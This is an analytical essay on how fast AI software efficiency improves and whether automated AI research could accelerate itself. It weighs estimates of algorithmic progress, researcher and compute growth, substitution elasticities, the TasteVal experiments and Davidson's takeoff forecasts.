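*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher 2025) compares the models that reached each capability level with the least computing. It estimates efficiency gains of 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023–2025, including improvements made after pre-training. A critic commenting on the post objects that most of this result comes from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers are widely thought to have used huge amounts of computing to make up for inefficient software, so when other companies matched them with much less, progress looked faster than it was among the most efficient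 models. Such comparisons can also produce absurd results over short periods. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the computing, which would be a gain of over 200 million-fold a year.

Ho's own best guess, including later stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2- to 50-fold. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. He adds that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and that public estimates of their computing have typically been too high.

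If outside analysts overestimate the computing behind recent models, they underestimate software progress. For example, if the newest models used a third of the computing that analysts assumed, but the figures for models from two years earlier were right, a measured gain of sixfold a year would really be about tenfold.

### Changes of pace

The growth-ratio estimate requires steady progress, but progress in language models has probably not been steady. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that growth in the best capability scores changed in April 2024, from 0.35 points a year to 0.69.

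The change in software may have been much larger. Over the whole period, the best scores rose by about 0.55 points a year, with about 0.30 from software and 0.25 from growth in training computing. If computing contributed 0.25 throughout, software's contribution rose from 0.10 before the break to 0.44 after it. The yearly efficiency gain would then have risen from 1.8-fold to about 13-fold, and for the same growth in effort, the estimate of r would be over four times as high after the break as before it.

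The method for detecting such breaks is not very reliable, since it reported an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. But Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses later data, also finds that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. As with Stockfish's neural network, the new approach may have made more easy improvements available. An r estimated from the years just after such a change could overstate later returns.

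OpenAI's pre-training progress sped up even more sharply, but at a different date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the company's figures for log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

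A comment in *gw's Shortform* (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the bend. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the bend as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Researchers had therefore kept working while this measure hardly moved. Matching each year's effort with the same year's improvement would give an r that is too low before the bend and too high after it. The curve also reflects both larger training runs and better software, so it isn't enough on its own to estimate r.

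### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models, changing one component at a time, to find out which innovations had produced the efficiency gains. They measured how much computing each version needed to predict text equally well. Most changes reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including a switch to a newer type of network, together reduced it 7.9-fold, whereas multiplying the individual reductions would have given 21.7-fold.

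Savings were larger in experiments that varied the size of the training runs. An LSTM, an older type of network, reads text one word at a time. The transformer, introduced in 2017, processes many words in parallel, and its advantage grows with the amount of computing used. It needed 7.9 times less computing than an LSTM to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, these results imply that switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the computing needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a better division of computing between the size of the network and the amount of text, reduces it by a further factor of 3.7. Measured in doublings, the two changes account for 88% of a reconstructed total gain of 3,360-fold.

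Epoch AI notes that the result concerns runs of about 10^23 operations but is extrapolated from experiments that used at most 10^18. Simply extending the measured trend gives a total of over 20,000-fold.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked for this kind of scale dependence in 2024 and judged it negligible. When they allowed the benefits of larger networks and more data to change over time, the fitted changes were close to zero. But published models grew larger as their software improved, which makes the effects of size and software hard to separate. Experiments that vary size deliberately are better evidence, even if they cover only small models.

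Scale dependence can inflate r because gains from larger computers get counted as research progress. Suppose the advantage of a new design over an old one grows with the cube root of the computing used. The computing used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, so the measured advantage would rise by 60% a year even if researchers discovered nothing new. If the number of researchers meanwhile grew at a continuous rate of 85% a year, the growth-ratio estimate would be 0.55. An analyst who used the new design as the reference would measure no progress.

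At 2017 budgets, a modern transformer already has a 77-fold advantage over an LSTM, which is 6.3 of the 11.7 doublings in the reconstructed total. Growing budgets can therefore explain at most the other 5.4 doublings, rather than 88% of the gains. Removing those 5.4 would lower r by a little under half.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects a smaller correction for the figures that AI companies calculate internally, because the companies probably compare each model with a recent predecessor. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026, and its 2025 software would have needed 10^26 to match the newer model. The apparent gain is 3.3-fold. To measure the gain on fixed hardware, the company should use the 2026 software to train a model with only 10^25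 operations. If the 2025 software needs 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold, and r falls by about a quarter.

Both the old and the new software in this comparison are transformers, so most of the transformer's growing advantage cancels out, which it does not do in a comparison that goes back to LSTMs. Davidson's argument is therefore a better defense of recent internal figures than of the 2012–2023 trend. He doesn't know how the companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data.

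A stronger form of scale dependence would stop progress altogether. In one model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), capability equals training computing, T, multiplied by either algorithm quality, A, or T, whichever is smaller:

C = min(A, T) · T

Better algorithms help until A reaches T. Further research then adds nothing until the training budget grows, whatever r was before. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also rule out an explosion driven by software alone, because algorithmic progress in their model comes from investment in computing.

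But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also raises the possibility that researchers concentrated on algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected budgets to grow. With fixed budgets, they would have had a reason to look for other improvements. The Chinese company DeepSeek had limited hardware and found algorithms that brought its models to the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by scale dependence.

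### Better training data

Part of the measured progress comes from better training data. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that few purely algorithmic changes of the previous three years had a massive effect, and that better data had a much larger effect than most of them. Developers used to train models on lightly filtered web pages. They now process the text heavily, and write or generate some of it for the tasks they want models to perform.

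The essay *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment in which researchers trained small models using different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text reduced the computing needed 12-fold, while replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. In doublings, the measure that matters for r, data contributed 3.6 and the recipe 1.9.

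Changing both reduced computing by only about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, although multiplying the two savings would give 44-fold. Separate gains also couldn't simply be multiplied in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

The share that comes from data may be smaller in the largest models. The experiment used at most 10^19 operations per run, and small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little room for useless text. Many changes to training recipes also let developers use more computing by keeping very large runs from breaking down, a benefit that doesn't appear in small runs.

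A gain from better data belongs in efficiency because it would still be available on fixed hardware, unlike a gain that depends on larger training runs. The research input is harder to measure, because a count of researchers leaves out the contractors and experts who write and grade training examples. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, one supplier of such data, has had revenue of over $1 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. If this work grew faster than the number of researchers, total effort did too, and the estimate of r is too high.

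Returns to data work could also fall. Most of the text collections in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, and filtering can improve a fixed archive only so far. Synthetic text might get around this limit, but the experimenters did not test it. They mention Ryan Greenblatt's argument that automated researchers could do much of this work well, because they can train small models on different texts and see which perform best. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* adds that software progress includes learning the same things from less data, so it need not rely on an ever-growing supply.

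Distillation trains a small model on the output of a larger one, which can make progress look faster than it is. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3% of the training computing, but only because Google had already trained BERT. A developer can use distillation to train small models with much less computing without improving its best model. Ho, Denain and colleagues therefore left distilled models out of their sixfold estimate.

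### Counting the researchers

For image recognition, Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of published authors. This works less well for language models, because many of the people who improve them train models at companies, which may never publish the results for commercial reasons. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative. It wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. Publications on language also leave out contributions from other fields, such as residual connections, which were developed for image recognition and are now used in transformers.

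Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried a measure based on OpenAI. They estimate that its staff grew at a continuous rate of about 85% a year between late 2022 and 2025, which compounds to 134% a year. They say AI companies in general almost double their headcounts each year, a continuous rate of just under 69%.

These rates probably overstate the growth of relevant effort. A company's total staff includes people who sell products and keep them running. OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and competitors, and Ho and Whitfill think academic research has grown more slowly. As with Intel in the chip data, a broader count would grow more slowly and give a higher r.

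Staff counts have recently begun to understate labour because AI systems now supply some of it. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50% after accounting for growth in the computing used for research.

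Even the lower share could change r considerably. Suppose staff grew at a continuous rate of 85% in a year when AI also doubled each researcher's output. Effective research labour then grew at a continuous rate of 154%. If efficiency rose sixfold that year, r would be 2.1 counting only staff and 1.2 counting effective labour.

### The resulting values of r

The table combines four rates of progress with three rates of growth in effort. The 30% rate is illustrative of a broad research community that includes universities and is not based on data. All growth rates of effort are continuous.

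| Growth of effort per year | 1.57-fold yearly gain (small-scale experiment) | 2.8-fold (2012–2023 trend) | 6-fold (combined benchmarks) | 10-fold (Ho's guess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% (OpenAI staff) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 69% (headcount doubles each year) | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 30% (illustrative broad field) | 1.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 7.7 |

Some of these pairs make more sense than others. The small-scale experiment used public recipes and text, so it pairs better with the broad field than with OpenAI's staff. The 2.8-fold trend mostly covers years before the OpenAI staff growth that Ho and Whitfill measured. The sixfold gain best matches the period of the staff data and gives an r of 2.1 to 2.6, before any correction for larger training runs, data work or research done by AI.

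Uncertainty about each rate widens the range further. With OpenAI's staff as the measure of effort, doubling times of 5 and 14 months give r values of 2.0 and 0.7. The LLaMA comparison's range of no gain to a 50-fold gain gives an r between 0 and 4.6. If Whitfill's most pessimistic correction to the 2012–2023 trend is right, r is about 0.14.

Ho writes that raising the assumed gain from threefold to tenfold a year should increase estimates of r several-fold. The growth-ratio formula uses the logarithm of the yearly gain, so the estimates only about double. Even doubling may be too much, since progress may have sped up in recent years, as Ho suspects. In that case, the tenfold rate should not be combined with effort data from an earlier period.

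Epoch AI also found, in unpublished work, that r for language models is at least as high as for image recognition, but outsiders could not check which measures of progress and effort it used. Ho and Whitfill later published an estimate, applying the Bayesian method of Erdil and colleagues to the threefold yearly gain and the number of papers about both natural language processing and deep learning. Their central estimate was higher than for image recognition, and the whole 90% interval was above 1. But the method again assumed a constant rate of progress, and the paper count has the weaknesses described above, so the interval leaves out much of the uncertainty.

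The table covers only training efficiency. Forethought cites an informal estimate that the amount of text a dollar buys from models of equal performance has doubled every 3.6 months since November 2021. This measure is closer to running efficiency, but it also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose a doubling time of six months as a compromise for both training and running efficiency. Combined with the growth of OpenAI's staff, that gives an r of 1.6.

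### Adding gains made after pre-training

After pre-training, developers train a model further to follow instructions and reason through problems. They can also let it use tools, such as a web browser. In a study that Epoch AI cites, individual techniques such as these usually improved performance by the same amount as using 5 to 30 times more training compute.

The 2012–2023 trend excludes gains from post-training, so a forecaster who wants to measure all software progress has to add them. Anthropic once informally estimated these gains at threefold a year, and multiplying that by the threefold gain from pre-training gives ninefold. Multiplying the sixfold gain from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by three would count some progress twice. All the models that advanced the frontier in that study after October 2024 were reasoning models, so their benchmark scores already include much of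 the gain from post-training. Multiplying anyway would give 18-fold and, with OpenAI's staff growth, raise r from 2.1 to 3.4.

For OpenAI's models from 2023 to late 2025, a broad capability measure would mostly reflect gains made after pre-training, so a forecaster who added those gains separately would count them twice. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4o with the reasoning models o1 and o3. Their pre-training losses, which measure errors in predicting text, were almost identical, but their scores on a general capability index were 127, 142.5 and 149. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in this period came after pre-training, apart from the larger size of GPT-4.5.

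Estimating r also requires converting one-off gains to annual rates. Early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. If that took two years of work, it adds a factor of 3.2 a year, but only on tasks where reasoning helps as much as it does in mathematics.

Training records may also omit some of the computing. If a developer uses 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 10^25 to teach the model to reason, an analyst who knows only the first figure will overstate the model's efficiency by a factor of two. Reasoning models write more text before they answer. If a new model needs five times as much computing per task, a data centre can complete only a fifth as many tasks at once, even though the model scores better on benchmarks. The capability scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues does not measure speed or price.

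Leaving out later training creates the opposite error if the measure of effort covers all staff. A laboratory may move most of its researchers from pre-training to reasoning, as the pattern of OpenAI's progress suggests it did. Dividing only the pre-training gains by the growth of the whole staff would then make r too low, because many of those researchers were working on improvements that were not counted.

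## Experimental compute as an unmeasured input

The estimates of r for AI software divide progress by the growth of a workforce, counted as either paper authors or company staff. But AI researchers also need computers to test their ideas, and at the leading companies computing power has grown faster than staff. Dividing progress by headcount growth therefore attributes to researchers gains that came partly from computing power. If a company kept the same 100 researchers but tripled their experimental compute every year, headcount growth would be zero, and any progress would seem to imply infinite returns.

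The error matters for forecasts of automated research, in which AI systems add labour to a fixed stock of computers. Chan and colleagues expect r to be lower in that situation than historical data suggest, partly because some algorithms work best in large training runs. Experimental compute is a separate problem because it affects how fast researchers find algorithms of any kind.

### A research function with two inputs

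The simplest correction replaces research effort in the Jones law with a combination of research labour, L, and experimental compute, E:

I = L^α · E^(1−α)

In this Cobb–Douglas form, α is the labour share and 1 − α is the compute share. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort, but doubling labour alone multiplies it by 2^α, which is only 1.26 if α is one third.

When both inputs grow steadily, research effort grows at the weighted average of their growth rates, so the growth-ratio estimate becomes

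r = λ/β = g_A / (α·g_L + (1−α)·g_E)

This is the return when researchers and their computers increase together. When automated research runs on fixed hardware, E stays constant and L rises in proportion to efficiency. The growth rate of efficiency is then proportional to A^(αλ−β), which rises only if α·r is above 1. With a labour share α of one third, r would have to exceed 3.

Ho and Whitfill supply figures for OpenAI after November 2022. In continuous rates, software efficiency grew by 1.1 a year (the familiar threefold gain), staff by 0.85 and compute by 1.3. They put the compute share at about two thirds. The same data then give three very different returns:

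| What grows | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Labour, with compute ignored | 1.1 / 0.85 | 1.3 |
| Labour and compute together | 1.1 / (⅓ × 0.85 + ⅔ × 1.3) | 0.96 |
| Labour only, with compute fixed | ⅓ × 0.96 | 0.32 |

If AI systems did all the research and λ were 1, each doubling of efficiency would take 15% less time than the last in the first case, 3% more in the second and 64% more in the third.

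The compute share comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, making compute 59% of the total. Counting only research staff, but adding their stock compensation and a broader set of R&D costs, raises the share to about 75%, and Ho and Whitfill use the middle of this range. A company that wants the most research for its money will shift its budget until the last dollar spent on compute achieves as much as the last dollar spent on salaries. In a Cobb–Douglas function, the spending shares then equal the exponents, so the budget can be used to estimate them.

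Raising the compute share from 59% to 75% lowers the return to both inputs together only from 0.99 to 0.93, because staff and compute grew at fairly similar rates. The return to labour alone falls further, from 0.40 to 0.23. It could be much higher if budgets are a poor guide to these shares. One informal guess for Anthropic is that doubling its researchers would speed up progress 1.5-fold and doubling its compute only 1.18-fold. That implies a labour share of 71% and, with the other figures unchanged, a return to labour on fixed compute of 0.8.

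The growth of compute is uncertain too. Ho and Whitfill took it from OpenAI's annual spending, but a dollar bought more computing each year. If their growth rate of 1.3 a year measures growth in spending, and chips improved by a further 0.4 a year, then compute grew by 1.7 a year. The return to both inputs then falls to 0.78.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses the same kind of weighted average and gets a return of about 1. It assumes that efficiency, labour and experimental compute all tripled each year, so the shares don't affect the result. It also includes a third input, the computing power that runs AI systems as researchers. This input was probably small until coding agents spread, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Leaving this input out of an estimate for 2026 would make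 r too high.

### Software that makes experiments cheaper

The number of experiments may grow even if the stock of chips is fixed. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers and perhaps twice as many experiments. If so, both inputs rise in proportion to A, and so does research effort. The condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1, but r is now estimated from both inputs, so the relevant figure in the table is 0.96, not 0.32.

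That is so close to the threshold that a small error could change the conclusion. A yearly efficiency gain of 3.2-fold instead of threefold would bring the return to 1, and a sixfold gain would bring it to 1.6. If the compute needed per experiment never fell, even a tenfold gain would leave the return at 0.67. How much to discount the return for fixed compute therefore depends mostly on whether better software also reduces the compute that experiments need.

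The compute needed per experiment might fall more slowly than the compute needed to run an AI researcher, because many experiments involve training a model. If each doubling in the efficiency of running models came with half a doubling in the number of experiments per chip, the return would be 0.64. The gap may narrow if research shifts from testing network designs to having models generate training data, since generating data also consists of running models.

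The argument fails if useful experiments have to be as large as the biggest training runs. Suppose a company has enough computing power for ten such experiments a year, and its software becomes twice as efficient. If it trains a better model with the same computing power per run, it can still run only ten experiments. It could instead train an equally capable model with half the computing power and run twenty experiments at that smaller size, but its AI researchers would then be cheaper without being more capable.

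Nobody has established how large experiments need to be. Gundlach and colleagues note that an innovation whose benefit grows with scale can look modest in a small test, so researchers may not recognise its value until they commit a lot of compute. However, Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and further research could improve these extrapolations.

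If a run a thousandth the size of a full run gives a reliable answer, the compute for one full run is enough for a thousand experiments. That is a large benefit, but if the ratio stays at a thousand, the number of experiments doesn't rise as software improves. For that number to rise, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small runs, so that the necessary experiments became an ever smaller fraction of a full run.

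### The elasticity of substitution

The Cobb–Douglas function also assumes that labour can always make up for scarce compute at the same proportional rate. With a labour share of one third, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research ten times as productive, and a millionfold increase makes it a hundred times as productive. But extra researchers might add almost nothing if all they can do is wait for experiments to finish.

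Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and companies spend a growing share of their budget on whichever gets cheaper. Below 1, they are complements. At exactly 1, spending shares stay constant and the research function is Cobb–Douglas. The general form is

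I = [α·L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)·E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

with both inputs set to 1 at their present levels. If σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Research effort then approaches a ceiling that depends on compute alone.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when progress would become explosive if AI systems supplied the labour and experimental compute stayed fixed. In terms of r and β, their conditions are:

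| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | α·r > 1 |
| Below 1 | β < 0 |

A negative β means that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any automation. But these are long-run conditions. If σ is only slightly below 1, progress can speed up considerably before the ceiling has much effect.

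The elasticity σ doesn't matter if software reduces the compute needed for each experiment at the same rate as it reduces the compute needed to run each AI researcher. Both inputs then double together, so research effort doubles for any value of σ.

### Conflicting estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu also tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They regressed the logarithm of research compute per employee on the logarithm of the wage divided by the price of compute, comparing each company with itself over time. The coefficient on the logarithm of that ratio is, by definition, the elasticity σ.

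The first version gave an estimate of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies had increased their compute per employee by far more than the change in price, as one would expect if compute and staff were good substitutes.

In the second version, the input was the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest models. Whitfill and Wu represented this by adding training compute to the regression, and the elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18 (0.42 with data errors). A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without more large experiments. The result reverses because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. Large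 experiments therefore became more expensive relative to staff, yet the companies devoted a growing share of spending to them.

The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. Headcounts came from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from other employees, and many of the wages came from job advertisements and salary websites. The largest problem is that Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024.

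That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant. With training compute also in the regression, the research compute figures add no information, so the second estimate depends entirely on how headcount moved with prices and training compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The ratio is also in doubt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the estimate of σ if the true ratio was constant, but it could affect it a lot if the true ratio changed over the decade.

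The first estimate does not account for the possibility that software made experiments cheaper. Correcting for this brings the elasticity closer to 1. Suppose the relative price of labour rose at a continuous rate of 50% a year and compute per employee at 129%. The estimated elasticity is then 129/50, or 2.58. If software efficiency also doubled every eight months, a continuous rate of 104% a year, then 104 percentage points should be added to both figures, because each chip could run more experiments and each experiment cost less. The corrected elasticity is 233/154, or about 1.5.

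Whitfill and Wu note that the first version uses better data, but that if it were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which they both co-authored, calls the findings inconclusive.

### Values borrowed from manufacturing

Before these estimates existed, Epoch AI used an elasticity of about 0.7, which the economists Oberfield and Raval had found for labour and capital in American factories. With equal weights on labour and compute, and λ at 1, this elasticity limits AI progress to between five and six times its present speed, however many AI researchers there are. With a compute weight of two thirds, the limit is below three.

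Davidson objects to applying such values to AI research because economists have measured substitution over modest changes in the ratio of labour to capital, while automation could increase research labour by several orders of magnitude. The published estimates also disagree. His range corresponds to elasticities between about 0.45 and 0.87, which imply a maximum speed-up of anywhere from twofold to a hundredfold.

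His more direct objection is historical. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of large experiments the field could run must have fallen. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. The argument is less convincing for individual companies, which could have raised their research budgets in step with the size of their training runs.

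The companies' spending is also evidence against a low elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and raw compute. Experimental compute has grown by many more orders of magnitude than the research workforce, and its price has fallen steeply. If the two were strong complements, compute should have become abundant and its share of research budgets should have shrunk, but it has not. Davidson accepts this as good evidence that σ is not far below 1. He considers it weaker evidence against a bottleneck in large experiments, because a company whose training runs keep growing has to spend more on compute just to run the same number.

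He concludes that σ for AI research is probably between about 0.83 and 1. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in labour would speed up progress six- to tenfold, so the exact value of σ makes little difference at first. A 100,000-fold increase would speed it up 20-fold at the bottom of the range and over 300-fold at the top. On these estimates, compute would be unlikely to stop an acceleration early on but could well do so later.

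### How efficiently AI systems use experiments

Company budgets provide little evidence about whether a better researcher needs less compute. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this directly in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight open-ended AI research problems, in areas such as selecting training data and adapting already trained models, and gave each participant 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip. The AI system under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second system, the same in every run, wrote the code, so programming skill had little effect on the result.

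Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions. At least two attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison. A system that needs 20 hours of computing to reach a score for which the expert needed 40 has a compute multiplier of 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The multiplier of the best available systems had doubled every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before then.

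In the two-input function, a multiplier of 2.3 has the same effect as 2.3 times as much experimental compute. With a compute share of two thirds, research would go 1.7 times as fast. Better researchers could therefore speed up research even if the number of researchers and the stock of chips stayed fixed, and a headcount wouldn't capture the gain. Whitfill and Wu treat all labour as identical, so their model leaves this gain out.

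Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more thinking can replace computing. They made an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep reasoning between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or the current experiment had ended. It cost 53% more money to run and used compute 1.38 times as efficiently as before, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. A researcher who can reliably predict an experiment's result does not have to use compute to run it. In a related test, models predicted the scores of completed experiments from the main study, given a description of each one and the scores of earlier experiments in the same run. The models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

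The multiplier may be lower in real AI research. Every problem came with a fast, reliable score, which company researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop was not statistically significant. The participants also didn't have to choose which problems were worth solving. The final scores that AI systems reached, regardless of compute, improved much more slowly than the multiplier. They doubled relative to the experts' scores about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

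More importantly for the bottleneck argument, every experiment fitted on one chip. The results show that AI systems can save compute when small experiments are informative, but not whether they could learn what works in the largest models without training models of that size. The experiments also ran one at a time, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching a result in half the time on the same machine, which is not the same as needing half as many machines.

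Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. If AI systems direct all experiments and no research money goes to people, progress sustains its own acceleration over most of the plausible range for how much improvements in AI systems add to research. If a third of spending still goes to human researchers, progress doesn't sustain its acceleration once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget, which is roughly half their share at OpenAI in 2024.

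### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and comparing how much each group discovers. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the company data, which is that staff, compute and training runs all grew together. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests varying labour as well, so that some teams get more people, some get more compute and some get both.

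Such a trial could estimate the labour share and the elasticity together. Under the Cobb–Douglas function with λ = 0.75 and a labour share of one third, doubling labour would speed up progress 1.19-fold, doubling compute 1.41-fold, and doubling both 1.68-fold, which is the product of the first two. Labour and compute would be complements if the measured speedup from doubling both were larger than the product of the separate speedups, and substitutes if it were smaller.

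Giving enough human teams their own staff and chips would be expensive. AI agents could replace them at lower cost, and experimenters could vary the number of agents and their computing budgets independently. It would be cheaper still for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Their answers would be guesses, but managers make this trade-off regularly. Chan and colleagues also want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Those figures would replace the shares that outsiders now infer from a single year's budget.

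A trial with small models would not show how large experiments need to be. Ho and Whitfill suggest testing how well algorithms found in small training runs work in larger ones. If the algorithms carry over easily, compute is less of a bottleneck. Testing this at the scale of the largest models takes a training run that only a few companies can afford.

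## How forecasters turn the cases into one exponent for AI software

No historical record measures r for automated AI research, so forecasters start from the most similar records and adjust for what they think those records leave out. Davidson wrote or co-wrote many of the best-known forecasts, and his successive estimates show how the method developed.

His 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* models AI gradually taking over cognitive tasks, each weighted by what people earned from it in 2020, while chips improve and investment in computing grows. Software is only one of several feedback loops in that model, so progress could accelerate even if r for software were below 1. Two Forethought papers from 2025 instead assume that AI systems do all the research and that the stock of computers is fixed, so whether progress accelerates depends on r for software.

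### The first estimate, from 1–4 to 0.5–2

The first of these papers, by Eth and Davidson, appeared in March 2025. It lists r values for efficiency alone, from 0.8 for chess to about 4 for algorithms in general, including the 1.4 for image recognition. Eth and Davidson thought that improvements made after the main training run, together with methods that let models think faster, could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that new capabilities could plausibly double it again. Applying both factors in full to 1.4 would give 5.6, but their best guess was a range of about 1 to 4.

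The forecasters then cut the range to 0.5–2 because researchers with a fixed stock of computers could not keep running more and larger experiments. The true value would be near the bottom if progress depends on large experiments, and near the top if developers can gain a lot from better prompts and tools. The size of the cut is a judgement, and the conclusion depends on it. The whole range was at or above the threshold of 1 before the cut, but afterwards the threshold was at the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale.

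### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five steps

In August 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden replaced this single cut with a series of adjustments in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. They began with the 1.4 for training efficiency in image recognition. Epoch AI's preliminary work suggested a somewhat higher value for language models, but Davidson and Houlden ignored the difference because it was speculative and probably minor.

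The first adjustment is for capability. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when the improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same computers. If training efficiency doubles, a developer can train a model that would previously have taken twice the computing. This better model does more research per unit of computing, a gain they call N doublings. It also takes about 1.4 times less computing to run than an equally good model trained with the old software, which adds half a doubling and brings the total to N + 0.5. Small machine-learning experiments suggest a total of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden gave more weight to the experiments and settled on 2, which raises r from 1.4 to 2.8.

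The second adjustment adds gains from after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. These can make a model much faster, but improving the same underlying model may bring steeply diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden multiplied their estimate by 1.45, which gives about 4.

The third adjustment lowers r from 4 to 3 because experimental compute would stop growing. The size of this cut is a compromise, and the forecasters could have justified a larger or smaller one. Their simulation gives labour and compute equal weight in research, so if experimental compute had grown as fast as the number of researchers, the two-input correction would halve r to 2. But they also argue that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and the number of those has not grown. If only those experiments matter, r needs no correction.

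The fourth adjustment accounts for the scale of hardware. Designs that only work at larger scales bring no gains when the stock of computers is fixed, so Davidson and Houlden replaced the 9-month doubling time for image recognition with the 16-month one. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 gives 1.7.

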